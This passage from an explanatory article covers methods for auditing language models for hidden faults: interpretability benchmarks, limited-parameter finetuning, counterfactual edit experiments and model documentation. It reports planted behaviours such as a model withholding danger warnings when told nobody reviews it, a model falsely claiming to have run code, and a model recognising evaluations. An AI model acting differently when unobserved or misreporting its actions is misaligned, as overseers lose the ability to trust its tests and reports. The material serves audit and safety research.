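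In a more successful case, the planted behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. On one version of the model, the agent found it in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight using the autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

These results measure a tool together with the agent that uses it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was not the strongest model available, and a better investigator might use more of the evidence. A developer who wants to know whether a tool works should look directly at its output as well as the investigator's success rate.

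### Pando

An auditor may learn a model's secret from its internals or by getting the model to reveal it, and a success rate does not distinguish between the two. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to control for this. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model receives ten facts about a car, such as its colour, condition and price, and decides whether to buy it. The rule uses one to four of those facts, such as buying only new cars that cost less than $50,000.

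A third of the models learned to give true reasons for their decisions, such as "yes, because the condition is new". Another third learned to give false reasons based on facts the rule did not use, such as the colour. The rest had no training in giving reasons.

For each model, an investigator received ten cases with the decisions it made and had to predict the model's decisions in 90 others. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from the ten cases and the output of one tool, then GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the other cases.

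| Information besides the ten cases | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

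When the model's explanations of its behavior were true, asking for them worked better than any white-box tool. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points. The best of these was relevance patching, which is related to the method that exposed the copyright tag in the horse pictures. Autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain.

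The gradient methods helped more with identifying the right facts than with predicting decisions. On a scale that reaches 100 when an investigator names every fact in the rule and no others, relevance patching scored 78.4 for models without explanations, compared with 61.6 for the ten cases alone. But an investigator can know that a decision depends on price without knowing the price at which it changes. A rule that uses four facts also has 16 possible outcomes to learn, so ten cases leave at least six of them unseen. On four-fact rules, even relevance patching predicted 60.8% of decisions correctly.

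Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. They used each tool to calculate an importance score for each fact about a car, then checked what made the scores vary. With relevance patching, more than half of the variation depended on whether the model's rule used the fact. With the logit lens, nearly half depended on which fact it was, and only about 2% on whether the rule used it. The logit lens could therefore show that the model was processing a car's brand without showing whether the brand affected the decision.

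A simple program with no access to the model's internals was about as accurate as the gradient methods. It is designed for a hidden rule that is known to be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. It generates many such trees, keeps those that fit the ten cases and combines their votes. Its accuracy was 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones. GPT-5.1 had therefore not made full use of the ten cases, and analyzing them better can help as much as looking inside the model. However, an auditor of a real model would rarely know the form of the hidden rule.

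### A limit on what internal access can add

There is a mathematical limit to how much any white-box tool can improve predictions. Let D be the cases an investigator has seen, V the model's explanation, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it and W the tool's output. Zhong and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ (best accuracy with W) − (best accuracy without W) ≤ √(I/2),

where I is the average information that W adds about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. The unit of information is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats. If the tool adds 0.005 nats, the limit is √(0.005/2) = 0.05, so accuracy can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

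The proof starts from the fact that the best prediction is always the more probable answer. A tool can improve accuracy only by changing the answers' probabilities, and large changes require a lot of information.

Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely before the investigator uses a tool. In half of the cases the tool's output raises the probability of "yes" to 55%, and in the other half it lowers it to 45%. The investigator can now be right 55% of the time instead of 50%. The information in this example is

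0.55 × ln(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.5) ≈ 0.005 nats,

so the tool achieves almost exactly the maximum gain. But if "yes" was already 90% likely and the tool moves it to 95% or 85%, the investigator will predict "yes" either way. The tool has added information without improving accuracy at all.

When an explanation is full and truthful, a white-box tool can add little to it, so I is close to zero. The formula doesn't give the size of I for a real tool, and its limit holds only for an investigator who makes the best possible use of the evidence. One who uses the ten cases badly, as GPT-5.1 seems to have done, could gain more than the limit from a tool that only points out what the cases already show.

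### Training a few parameters

All these methods ask what a model does or how it works. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, instead measure how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They reason that a model which already has a behaviour, but shows it only in rare situations, should need less training to show it everywhere. The procedure is as follows:

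1. Collect a few hundred examples of an assistant openly showing the suspected behaviour.
2. Train the model on them briefly, usually for 100 steps, while allowing only a small random share of its trainable parameters to change.
3. Have a judge model score how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts.
4. Train another copy with all the trainable parameters, and divide the first score by the second.
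5. Repeat the test with a model, or a behaviour, for which there is no reason to expect a hidden tendency.

The result of step 4 is

R = score after limited training / score after full training.

If one model scores 60 after limited training and 80 after full training, R is 0.75. If a comparison model scores 10 and 80, R is about 0.13, so the first model is more suspicious. If the share of parameters is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour easily.

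The researchers first planted five behaviours in copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. One copy failed to warn users of obvious dangers, but only if its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. Ten common tricks for exposing hidden behaviour could not distinguish these copies from harmless ones. Limited training did distinguish them, usually most clearly when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change. It also separated seven models with *AuditBench* behaviours from the original Qwen3-14B, although the training examples were related to the planted behaviours but not identical to them. However, the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviours clearly before the test.

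Kane and colleagues then tested two behaviours that nobody had planted. Earlier research had found that Gemma 3 27B writes as if it were distressed after several turns of some conversations. Gemma learned to write this way openly nearly as well with 15% to 25% of the parameters in a small add-on free to change as with all of them, while two comparison models did not. A large search for strange behaviour had also found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B write that it has run code when it has not. With 5% of the parameters free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two others that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

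The difference in R for Qwen may also partly reflect the model's resistance to the comparison behaviours, because safety training probably discourages recommending hard drugs more than it discourages claiming to have run some code. This is less of a concern for Gemma, whose comparison behaviours were answering in Greek and mentioning birds, since safety training is unlikely to discourage either.

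The method can reveal a behaviour even when nobody knows what triggers it, but it doesn't identify the trigger. It also needs examples of the behaviour, so it can only test for behaviours that somebody already suspects. Kane and colleagues have not established how often it misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there, and they have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

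### How planted faults differ from natural ones

All this evidence comes from planted faults, which may be nothing like those that emerge during a model's ordinary training. Casper and colleagues themselves warned in 2023 that planting creates an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so debugging real faults may be much harder. *AuditBench* gives a similar warning, based on research showing that this kind of narrow training changes only a small and readable part of what a model represents.

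*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that the way a fault is trained into a model affects how easily interpretability methods can reveal it. Ease of detection depended on the training objective, the behaviour, the model's architecture and how the training data was generated. Large differences remained even after the researchers allowed for how strongly each model showed its fault. Faults were often harder to find when they were integrated into broader training, which is more realistic than adding them at the end.

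Planting a fault can also damage a model unintentionally. Some of the early models in *AuditBench* didn't stop at the end of an answer and went on to invent the user's reply. An agent that reported these invented replies would have received no credit for finding a real fault. The researchers traced the problem to training data in which about 11% of the pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

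*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking for such damage. A valid test model should show the planted behaviour reliably, remain about as capable as the original, and still produce natural reasoning and activations. Few earlier studies measured all these properties. For Anthropic's model with the hidden objective, for example, the developers reported only the first of them.

Zhong and colleagues reply that failure in an easy setting is still strong evidence against a method, even if success on planted faults proves little. Their models are small, their rules are simple, and every fact in a rule appears in the input. A method that can't find the rule under these conditions is unlikely to find a subtler one in a larger model.

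That seems right for most of the tools, but a setting that makes one tool's task easier can make another's harder. The autoencoders in both benchmarks were trained on the original Gemma and Llama models, before the faults were planted. They may have no feature for a rule that researchers added afterwards, whereas a natural weakness would already have been present when the autoencoder was trained. Gradients avoid this problem because they are computed directly from the altered model. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against using a ready-made autoencoder on a retrained model than against autoencoders in general. Similarly, models trained to deny a fault may be harder to investigate by conversation than a model that merely does badly on rainy nights.

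Researchers can avoid planting faults by testing inspection methods on natural faults that have already been confirmed, such as Gemma's apparent distress. But these include only faults that earlier methods found, so a method could do well on all of them and still miss kinds of weakness that no one has found yet.

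## Confirming that a suspected weakness is real and what causes it

A natural fault can serve as a test case only after someone has confirmed it. Developers also need to confirm a suspected weakness before they retrain a model or warn its users, because a weak group, a heat map or a labelled feature can mislead. They usually do this with a counterfactual experiment, in which they change one thing in an input, run the model again many times and measure how its behaviour changes.

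Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe such a case. A user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a small function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min,

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the wrong range, claiming for example that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. An investigator might suspect that the names "max" and "min" misled it, and could check this in five steps.

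1. **State the suspicion as a prediction.** If the names cause the error, renaming them should remove most of the wrong answers.
2. **Change one thing.** The investigator renames the two parameters "a" and "b" and leaves the rest of the script alone.
3. **Run the model many times.** A language model picks its words partly at random, so a single correct answer proves little. The investigator also decides beforehand what counts as a wrong answer.
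4. **Compare with controls.** Other edits test rival explanations, such as the surrounding code confusing the model.
5. **Have someone else judge the evidence.** The judge checks that each edit changed only what it was supposed to change and that the results support the explanation.

With the names "a" and "b", Gemma gave the wrong range in only one of 30 answers. The other edits narrow down the cause.

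| Change to the prompt | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" changes, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changes, to "offset" | 7% |
| They become "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| They become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment explains what the two parameters do | 73% |
| The user asks Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

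Changing either name alone removed most of the errors, so the problem depends mainly on the two names appearing together. "Upper" and "lower", which also suggest the limits of a range, still caused many errors. The ordinary words "multiplier" and "offset" worked nearly as well as single letters, which is evidence against the rival explanation that letters force the model to read the code more carefully than familiar words do. The surrounding code made no clear difference.

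The last two rows are less conclusive. With 30 answers each, the 14-point improvement from the comment has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the comment may have helped considerably or not at all. Asking for bugs halved the error rate, but many errors remained, so the investigation lists as refuted the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to stay helpful. The remaining errors show only that this idea can't be the whole explanation. The request may also have worked by making Gemma check the code more carefully.

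### CHIVE

A four-stage program called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) found this error and ran all the experiments. Karvonen and colleagues built it to look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, where nobody has planted a fault.

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
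2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. It pursues behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of the answers. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that another model can answer from a single response, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and compares the rates. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments, including some meant to refute rival explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
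4. **Verify.** A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. The researchers average five such scores and keep investigations that reach at least 8.

Screening took the most manual work. Given only written criteria, the investigator picked dull and repetitive behaviours, so the researchers added 185 examples and revised the instructions many times.

An investigation costs about $1 to $2. In the more thorough version, screening costs $0.20, the experiments $0.96 and the judging $0.75, not counting the cost of running the target model. The researchers think one judgement would probably be enough, which would save most of the judging cost. Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price of Opus.

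Opus both investigates and judges, so the judging is less independent than it may seem. A second copy of Opus can catch a careless edit, but it may also find the same wrong explanation convincing. The researchers expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and use only the measured effects of the edits as evidence.

CHIVE counts a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. It discards claims in between because the effects of those edits are unclear. A single threshold at 30 points would put many claims on the wrong side by chance, because the difference between two rates near 50%, each measured on 30 answers, has a margin of error of about 25 points. "False" means that the experiment found no large effect, but a moderate one may still exist.

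CHIVE calculates the original rate from the same 30 answers in which the behaviour was found, so that rate will tend to be slightly too high, just as the lowest score among 200 groups tends to be too low. This would be easy to correct by running the unedited prompt again. The bias hardly matters for an error in 26 of 30 answers, but it could matter for one that barely reached the 30% threshold.

The researchers also had another agent repeat each edit from a description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", without seeing the exact text. For Gemma, about one claim in eight failed this check, and those results may have depended on the particular wording of the original edit. Another check removed edits that had changed several things at once, which is easy to do by mistake in a long prompt.

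### Whether inspection tools help to predict the result

Karvonen and colleagues then used these claims to test three tools that read activations. They gave another language model, the predictor, a conversation and a proposed edit, and it estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The predictor could use one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma (guessing gives 0.5).

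| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Also a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools made Gemini's predictions better than reading the conversation alone, and two made them clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's instructions and settings, but this produced no gain.

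The predictors did use the tools' output. When a user asked for a small model to build a chatbot, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge the claim that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must reply in natural language would change its recommendation. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate of the probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25.

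In another case, Gemma had to look up streaming goals on Twitch and chose the channel "xqc", although the user had not named one. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Given these descriptions, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without them, it had leaned towards the right answer.

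The tools' output usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the conversation. The predictor needed evidence of whether the edited part caused the behaviour. Among 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of the cause for three (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of these claims, but also for 30% of claims in which the edit had no effect.

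Planted faults may have made such tools look more useful than they are. A model trained to keep a secret word may represent that word internally even when the conversation doesn't mention it, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. Gemma's error came from two names in the prompt, so an investigator learns little by also finding them in the activations. Results in *AuditBench* and *Pando* were already mixed, and this test gives reason to doubt the tools' usefulness for faults that nobody planted, too.

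The results do not cover steering. The predictors could only read activations, since changing them, as steering does, would come close to running the experiment itself. The researchers did not test circuit tracing either. Nobody knows how high a score is possible, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

The task is also a stand-in for real auditing, because anyone who can run Gemma can rename the parameters and see what happens without a tool to predict the result. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the study, one of the researchers argues that the tools are most useful where such edits are impractical. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it recognises a test. To check this with edits, an auditor would have to invent a realistic situation in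 which the model could do serious harm, which is extremely difficult.

That argument is about where the tools would be most valuable, and it is not evidence that they work there. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues say the failure on simple behaviours is discouraging for harder ones. They conclude that people should treat a causal claim based on such a tool only as "suggestive evidence".

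A tool could still be useful for suggesting explanations to test. The researchers took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had done this, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, each model named the cause the autoencoder had suggested within its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that choosing between plausible explanations is often harder than thinking of one.

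### Asking the model for the cause

A model's explanation of its answer may be plausible and still leave out a cause. In one of CHIVE's investigations, Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its written reasoning mentioned that the programme had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the programme to the end, Qwen chose it in only four of 30 answers. Reading the reasoning would not have revealed the effect of the order.

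Karvonen and colleagues tried to train models to predict such effects, using tens of thousands of claims about each model's own behaviour. They then tested the models on questions with a planted hint, such as a user's opinion about who was to blame in a quarrel. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the opinion had affected the verdict and 9% of those where it had not.

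When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen also predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. The models' accurate predictions about themselves therefore don't show that they had learned to observe their own workings. A model trained this way can suggest possible weaknesses with little effort, but a developer still has to run the edits to confirm them.

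### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some places matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that research on the internals of AI models has a similar problem. It cites studies in which heat maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have no learned behaviour to explain. The 2018 randomisation test for heat maps was an early example of checking a method on such networks.

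Correcting for multiple tests removes the false result in the salmon study, but it is often not enough for a neural network. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a film review is positive, from a model's activations. Even a network with random parameters gives "wonderful" and "terrible" different activations, so a probe can learn which ones go with positive reviews. The probe's success shows that the activations contain this information, but the information may come from the words themselves rather than from anything the network learned.

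The remedy is to apply the same method to random versions of the network and compare the scores:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1),

where *B* is the number of random networks. If seven out of 100 do at least as well, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is weak evidence that the result depends on anything the model learned. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% level, because the lowest possible value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

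Méloux and colleagues ran this test on BERT with 1,000 film reviews. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random versions on any layer. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, it could do so only on the middle layers. A third experiment probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the locations of places. The numbers that represent each place name before the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained model's last layers did clearly better than random ones.

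These results show that this probe is poor evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment, though BERT may still have done so. As Méloux and colleagues point out, passing the test is only a minimal requirement, just as it was for heat maps.

Researchers can also randomise the tool instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on real language models but kept part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features were and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model. The results show that high scores can't prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, though they are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they seem, because the free parts still learned from real activations.

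A second experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. In its more realistic version, three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent, which supports the concern that a rare property may never get its own feature.

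### Rival explanations of the same circuit

Random controls do not help when several explanations fit a trained network equally well. In a minimal example from Méloux and colleagues, a network receives an input of 0 or 1, units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A common way to test a proposed circuit is to switch off everything else and see whether the output stays the same. Either unit passes this test on its own, so two researchers could publish different circuits with perfect scores.

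The explanations differ only in what they predict for other experiments. The table shows the output when the input is 0 and a researcher forces one unit to 1.

| Experiment | Real output | Prediction if only A matters | Prediction if only B matters | Prediction if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Force B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last explanation predicts both results. Preferring the simplest explanation would not have helped, because the circuits with one unit are simpler than the correct one. Large networks often contain such backup routes, and researchers rarely know in advance which experiment will reveal them.

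Covering the snow or the fence alone did not change the answer "wolf", because either was enough to produce it. Editing one part of a prompt at a time can miss causes in the same way. Gemma's error was easier to trace because it depended on both names. If removing each of two suspected causes separately does not change the output, the investigator should also remove them together.

Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to support any claim about a model's internals with three kinds of check:

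- **Controls without the supposed mechanism.** These include networks with random parameters, networks with a single randomised block, and shuffled labels. Randomising one block, for example, tests whether the result depends on what that block learned.
- **Rival explanations.** Researchers should say which alternatives their experiments rule out. If several remain, they should report all of them.
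- **Stated uncertainty.** Researchers should repeat the analysis with other random seeds, data and settings, and report how much the explanation changes.

Most of these controls take little compute, because they reuse stored activations or need only a few extra runs. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce suspicions. A developer can therefore browse features without the controls, but should run them before telling anyone that a feature causes a fault.

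### What a confirmed cause leaves open

The experiments on Gemma showed that two parameter names cause most of its errors on one prompt. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations do not cover the model's internal computation or the training data behind a behaviour.

The internal mechanism matters because the same error can arise in different ways. Gemma often traced the function's steps correctly and then gave the wrong range in its summary. It may have represented the right range internally and then overridden it, or it may never have worked out the range. Renaming the parameters prevents the error in both cases, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

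Users who know what triggers an error can avoid it, but developers who know its source in training can correct the data and retrain the model. Gemma may have seen many functions in which "max" and "min" are the limits of the output, but the experiments did not examine its training data. In one of the four published autoencoder cases, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data included prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

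Finally, 30 answers to one prompt don't show how far a weakness extends. In another investigation, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The investigator tried other prompts and found the same substitution with MATLAB but never with R or JavaScript, which roughly indicates its limits. A developer would need to test Gemma on many functions with misleading parameter names, in several programming languages, and on functions with accurate ones. The error rates would show whether the weakness affects code in general or little more than one function in an animation script.

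## Writing the weaknesses into model cards, system cards and legal files

Experiments traced Gemma's wrong ranges to two parameter names, but this helps other programmers only if somebody records the result where they will look for it. Researchers and companies have proposed several kinds of document for this, and lawmakers now require some of them. Most contain more about how developers made a model than about where it fails.

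### What a model card contains

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) suggested one to two pages with nine sections.

| Section | What the developer writes | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address | How developers made the model |
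| Intended use | Main uses and users, and unsuitable uses | Where it may fail |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect results | Where it may fail |
| Metrics | Measures of error and their uncertainty | How developers tested it |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, and the reasons for choosing them | How developers tested it |
| Training data | The same for the training data, if the developer can disclose it | How developers made the model |
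| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Where it fails |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and precautions | Where it may fail |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further tests needed, advice | Where it may fail |

The quantitative analyses matter most to someone looking for weak points. Mitchell and colleagues want results for combinations of factors because separate results can hide a problem. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But it had hired only white women as secretaries and only Black men for the factory.

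"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed real smiles more often in men overall than in women. The card lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use, because the people who labelled the training pictures judged only how faces looked.

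A developer can still fill in all nine sections without listing a single failure. An average score would be enough for "quantitative analyses" and a general warning for "caveats".

### From single models to whole services

Many products combine several models. A service that translates speech may use one model to transcribe the words and another to translate them. If the transcriber gets 95% of sentences right and the translator gets 95% of those right, only about 90% come out correct, and neither model's card would contain that figure.

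*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2018) proposed a document for the whole service, modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard and reports its own tests. A FactSheet covers the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of its data and models). The supplier may add test results but may not remove any, so disappointing results stay on record. Every change to the service requires a new version of the FactSheet.

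The sample that Hind and colleagues later gave to developers at IBM had 39 questions. They also tried a version with ten, including one about the circumstances in which the model performs poorly. Answering that question would record more about the model's weaknesses than most of a model card does.

System cards also cover more than the model. According to Partnership on AI's *Research Themes on Documentation for Transparency*, documentation for models and systems grew out of earlier work on documenting datasets. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023, and other developers of large language models have since published their own. Some are more than 100 pages long.

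A system card describes a model together with its safeguards, which can greatly change the failure rate. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 2% of tests with harmful requests, and a filter blocks nine out of ten of those answers, so dangerous instructions reach the user in only 0.2% of tests. The card should give both rates, because the lower one is accurate for the developer's own app, but a company that uses the model without the filter will get 2%.

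### One useful entry

The table shows what an entry could look like for an invented pedestrian detector.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | Misses pedestrians on rainy nights |
| Condition | Rain after dark, with street lamps reflected in a wet road |
| Failure rate | Missed 120 of 300 pedestrians (40%, margin of error 5.5 points). On fine nights it missed 15 of 300 (5%). |
| Cause | Probably the reflections. Engineers edited them out of 100 images in which the detector had missed a pedestrian, and it then found 70 of the pedestrians. After equally large edits elsewhere in the same images, it found 8. |
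| How engineers found it | They compared old test results by weather and time of day, then confirmed the weakness on 300 new images |
| Version | Detector 2.3, tested on 14 September 2026 |
| Advice | Do not rely on this detector for braking on rainy nights. Add a sensor that works without light. |
| Not tested | Snow, fog |

A sentence such as "performance may vary in adverse weather" would also be true, but a car maker could not use it to decide anything. It gives no failure rate, so nobody can tell whether the problem is minor or disqualifying. It also covers snow and fog, which nobody tested.

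The sample size belongs next to the percentage because four misses in ten images would also be 40%, but the true rate could then be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The rate for fine nights shows that darkness alone is not the problem. The edits elsewhere in the image, listed under "cause", are the control.

Good results need sample sizes too. If a detector misses nobody in *n* images, its true failure rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This is the rate at which a run of *n* successes would happen only 5% of the time:

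(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model misses no pedestrians in 300 test images, its true miss rate could still be 1%. "No weakness found in 300 cases" is therefore more accurate than "no weakness". If a form only has a box left empty, readers can't tell which of these it means, or whether the model was tested at all.

### Recording how a weakness came to light

The same percentage can mean different things depending on where it came from, so the entry has to name the method.

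| Source of the finding | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Test on cases typical of real use | Roughly how often the failure will occur |
| Automated search for failures | The failure exists, but its rate in the search is usually too high for ordinary use |
| Inspection of the model's internals | A possible cause, until an experiment confirms it |
| Outside testers | The developer did not produce the result alone, though the testers may have had little time or access |
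| Incident in use | The failure happened at least once, at an unknown rate |

Evidence for one weakness can come from several sources. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes remarked during automated audits that it was probably being tested. Two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also noticed these remarks. When Anthropic's researchers weakened internal representations connected with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some settings. Together, these findings suggest much more strongly than the remarks alone that good results in some tests depended partly on the model recognising them as tests.

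A card that a developer publishes on release day can contain little or nothing about incidents in public use, because the public has not used the model yet. These incidents will remain largely missing from the card unless the developer updates it later.

### How much developers fill in

Most public models have no card. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, when it hosted more than 1.5 million of them. The paper reports that over 60% had no card, although another passage puts the figure at over 50%. Fewer than 15% reported accuracy. A developer who does not publish an average score is unlikely to publish failure rates for particular conditions.

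These figures somewhat overstate the problem for users, since many of the models are experiments that hardly anyone downloads. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers the same website as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of the 74,970 models (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for particular sections.

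| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described a model's training more than four times as often as its limitations. Some limitations sections consisted of disclaimers, such as that the model was "not intended for production", and others dealt with the training data. Only 27.2% of the sections discussed the model's own limits, which comes to about 1,500 cards, or one for every 50 models on the website.

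The program that sorted the cards recognised sections by keywords, so it may have missed limitations under unusual headings. The data are also four years old and predate ChatGPT. But the share of cards with a section on limitations was falling at the time.

Large companies document their models more thoroughly, though not always in ways that help someone looking for weaknesses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

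The average for all companies was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop comes from a stricter test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises comparing the two years with care for the same reason. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

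Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish some results from risk tests, but often too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. Outsiders could also test only about half of the safety claims that Moshood and colleagues took from two newer system cards in 2026.

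The index is also a poor measure of how well companies report weaknesses. Its 2025 edition merged limitations into a general category of risks. None of its 100 indicators covers whether a company lists the conditions in which its model fails, so a company could score well without publishing such a list.

Records of how developers made their models also have gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

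### What the law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires some documentation. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) matched the contents of model cards with a draft of the Act, including a description of a model's capabilities and limitations. The final law has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications.

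| Who has the duty | Document | Content about weaknesses | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
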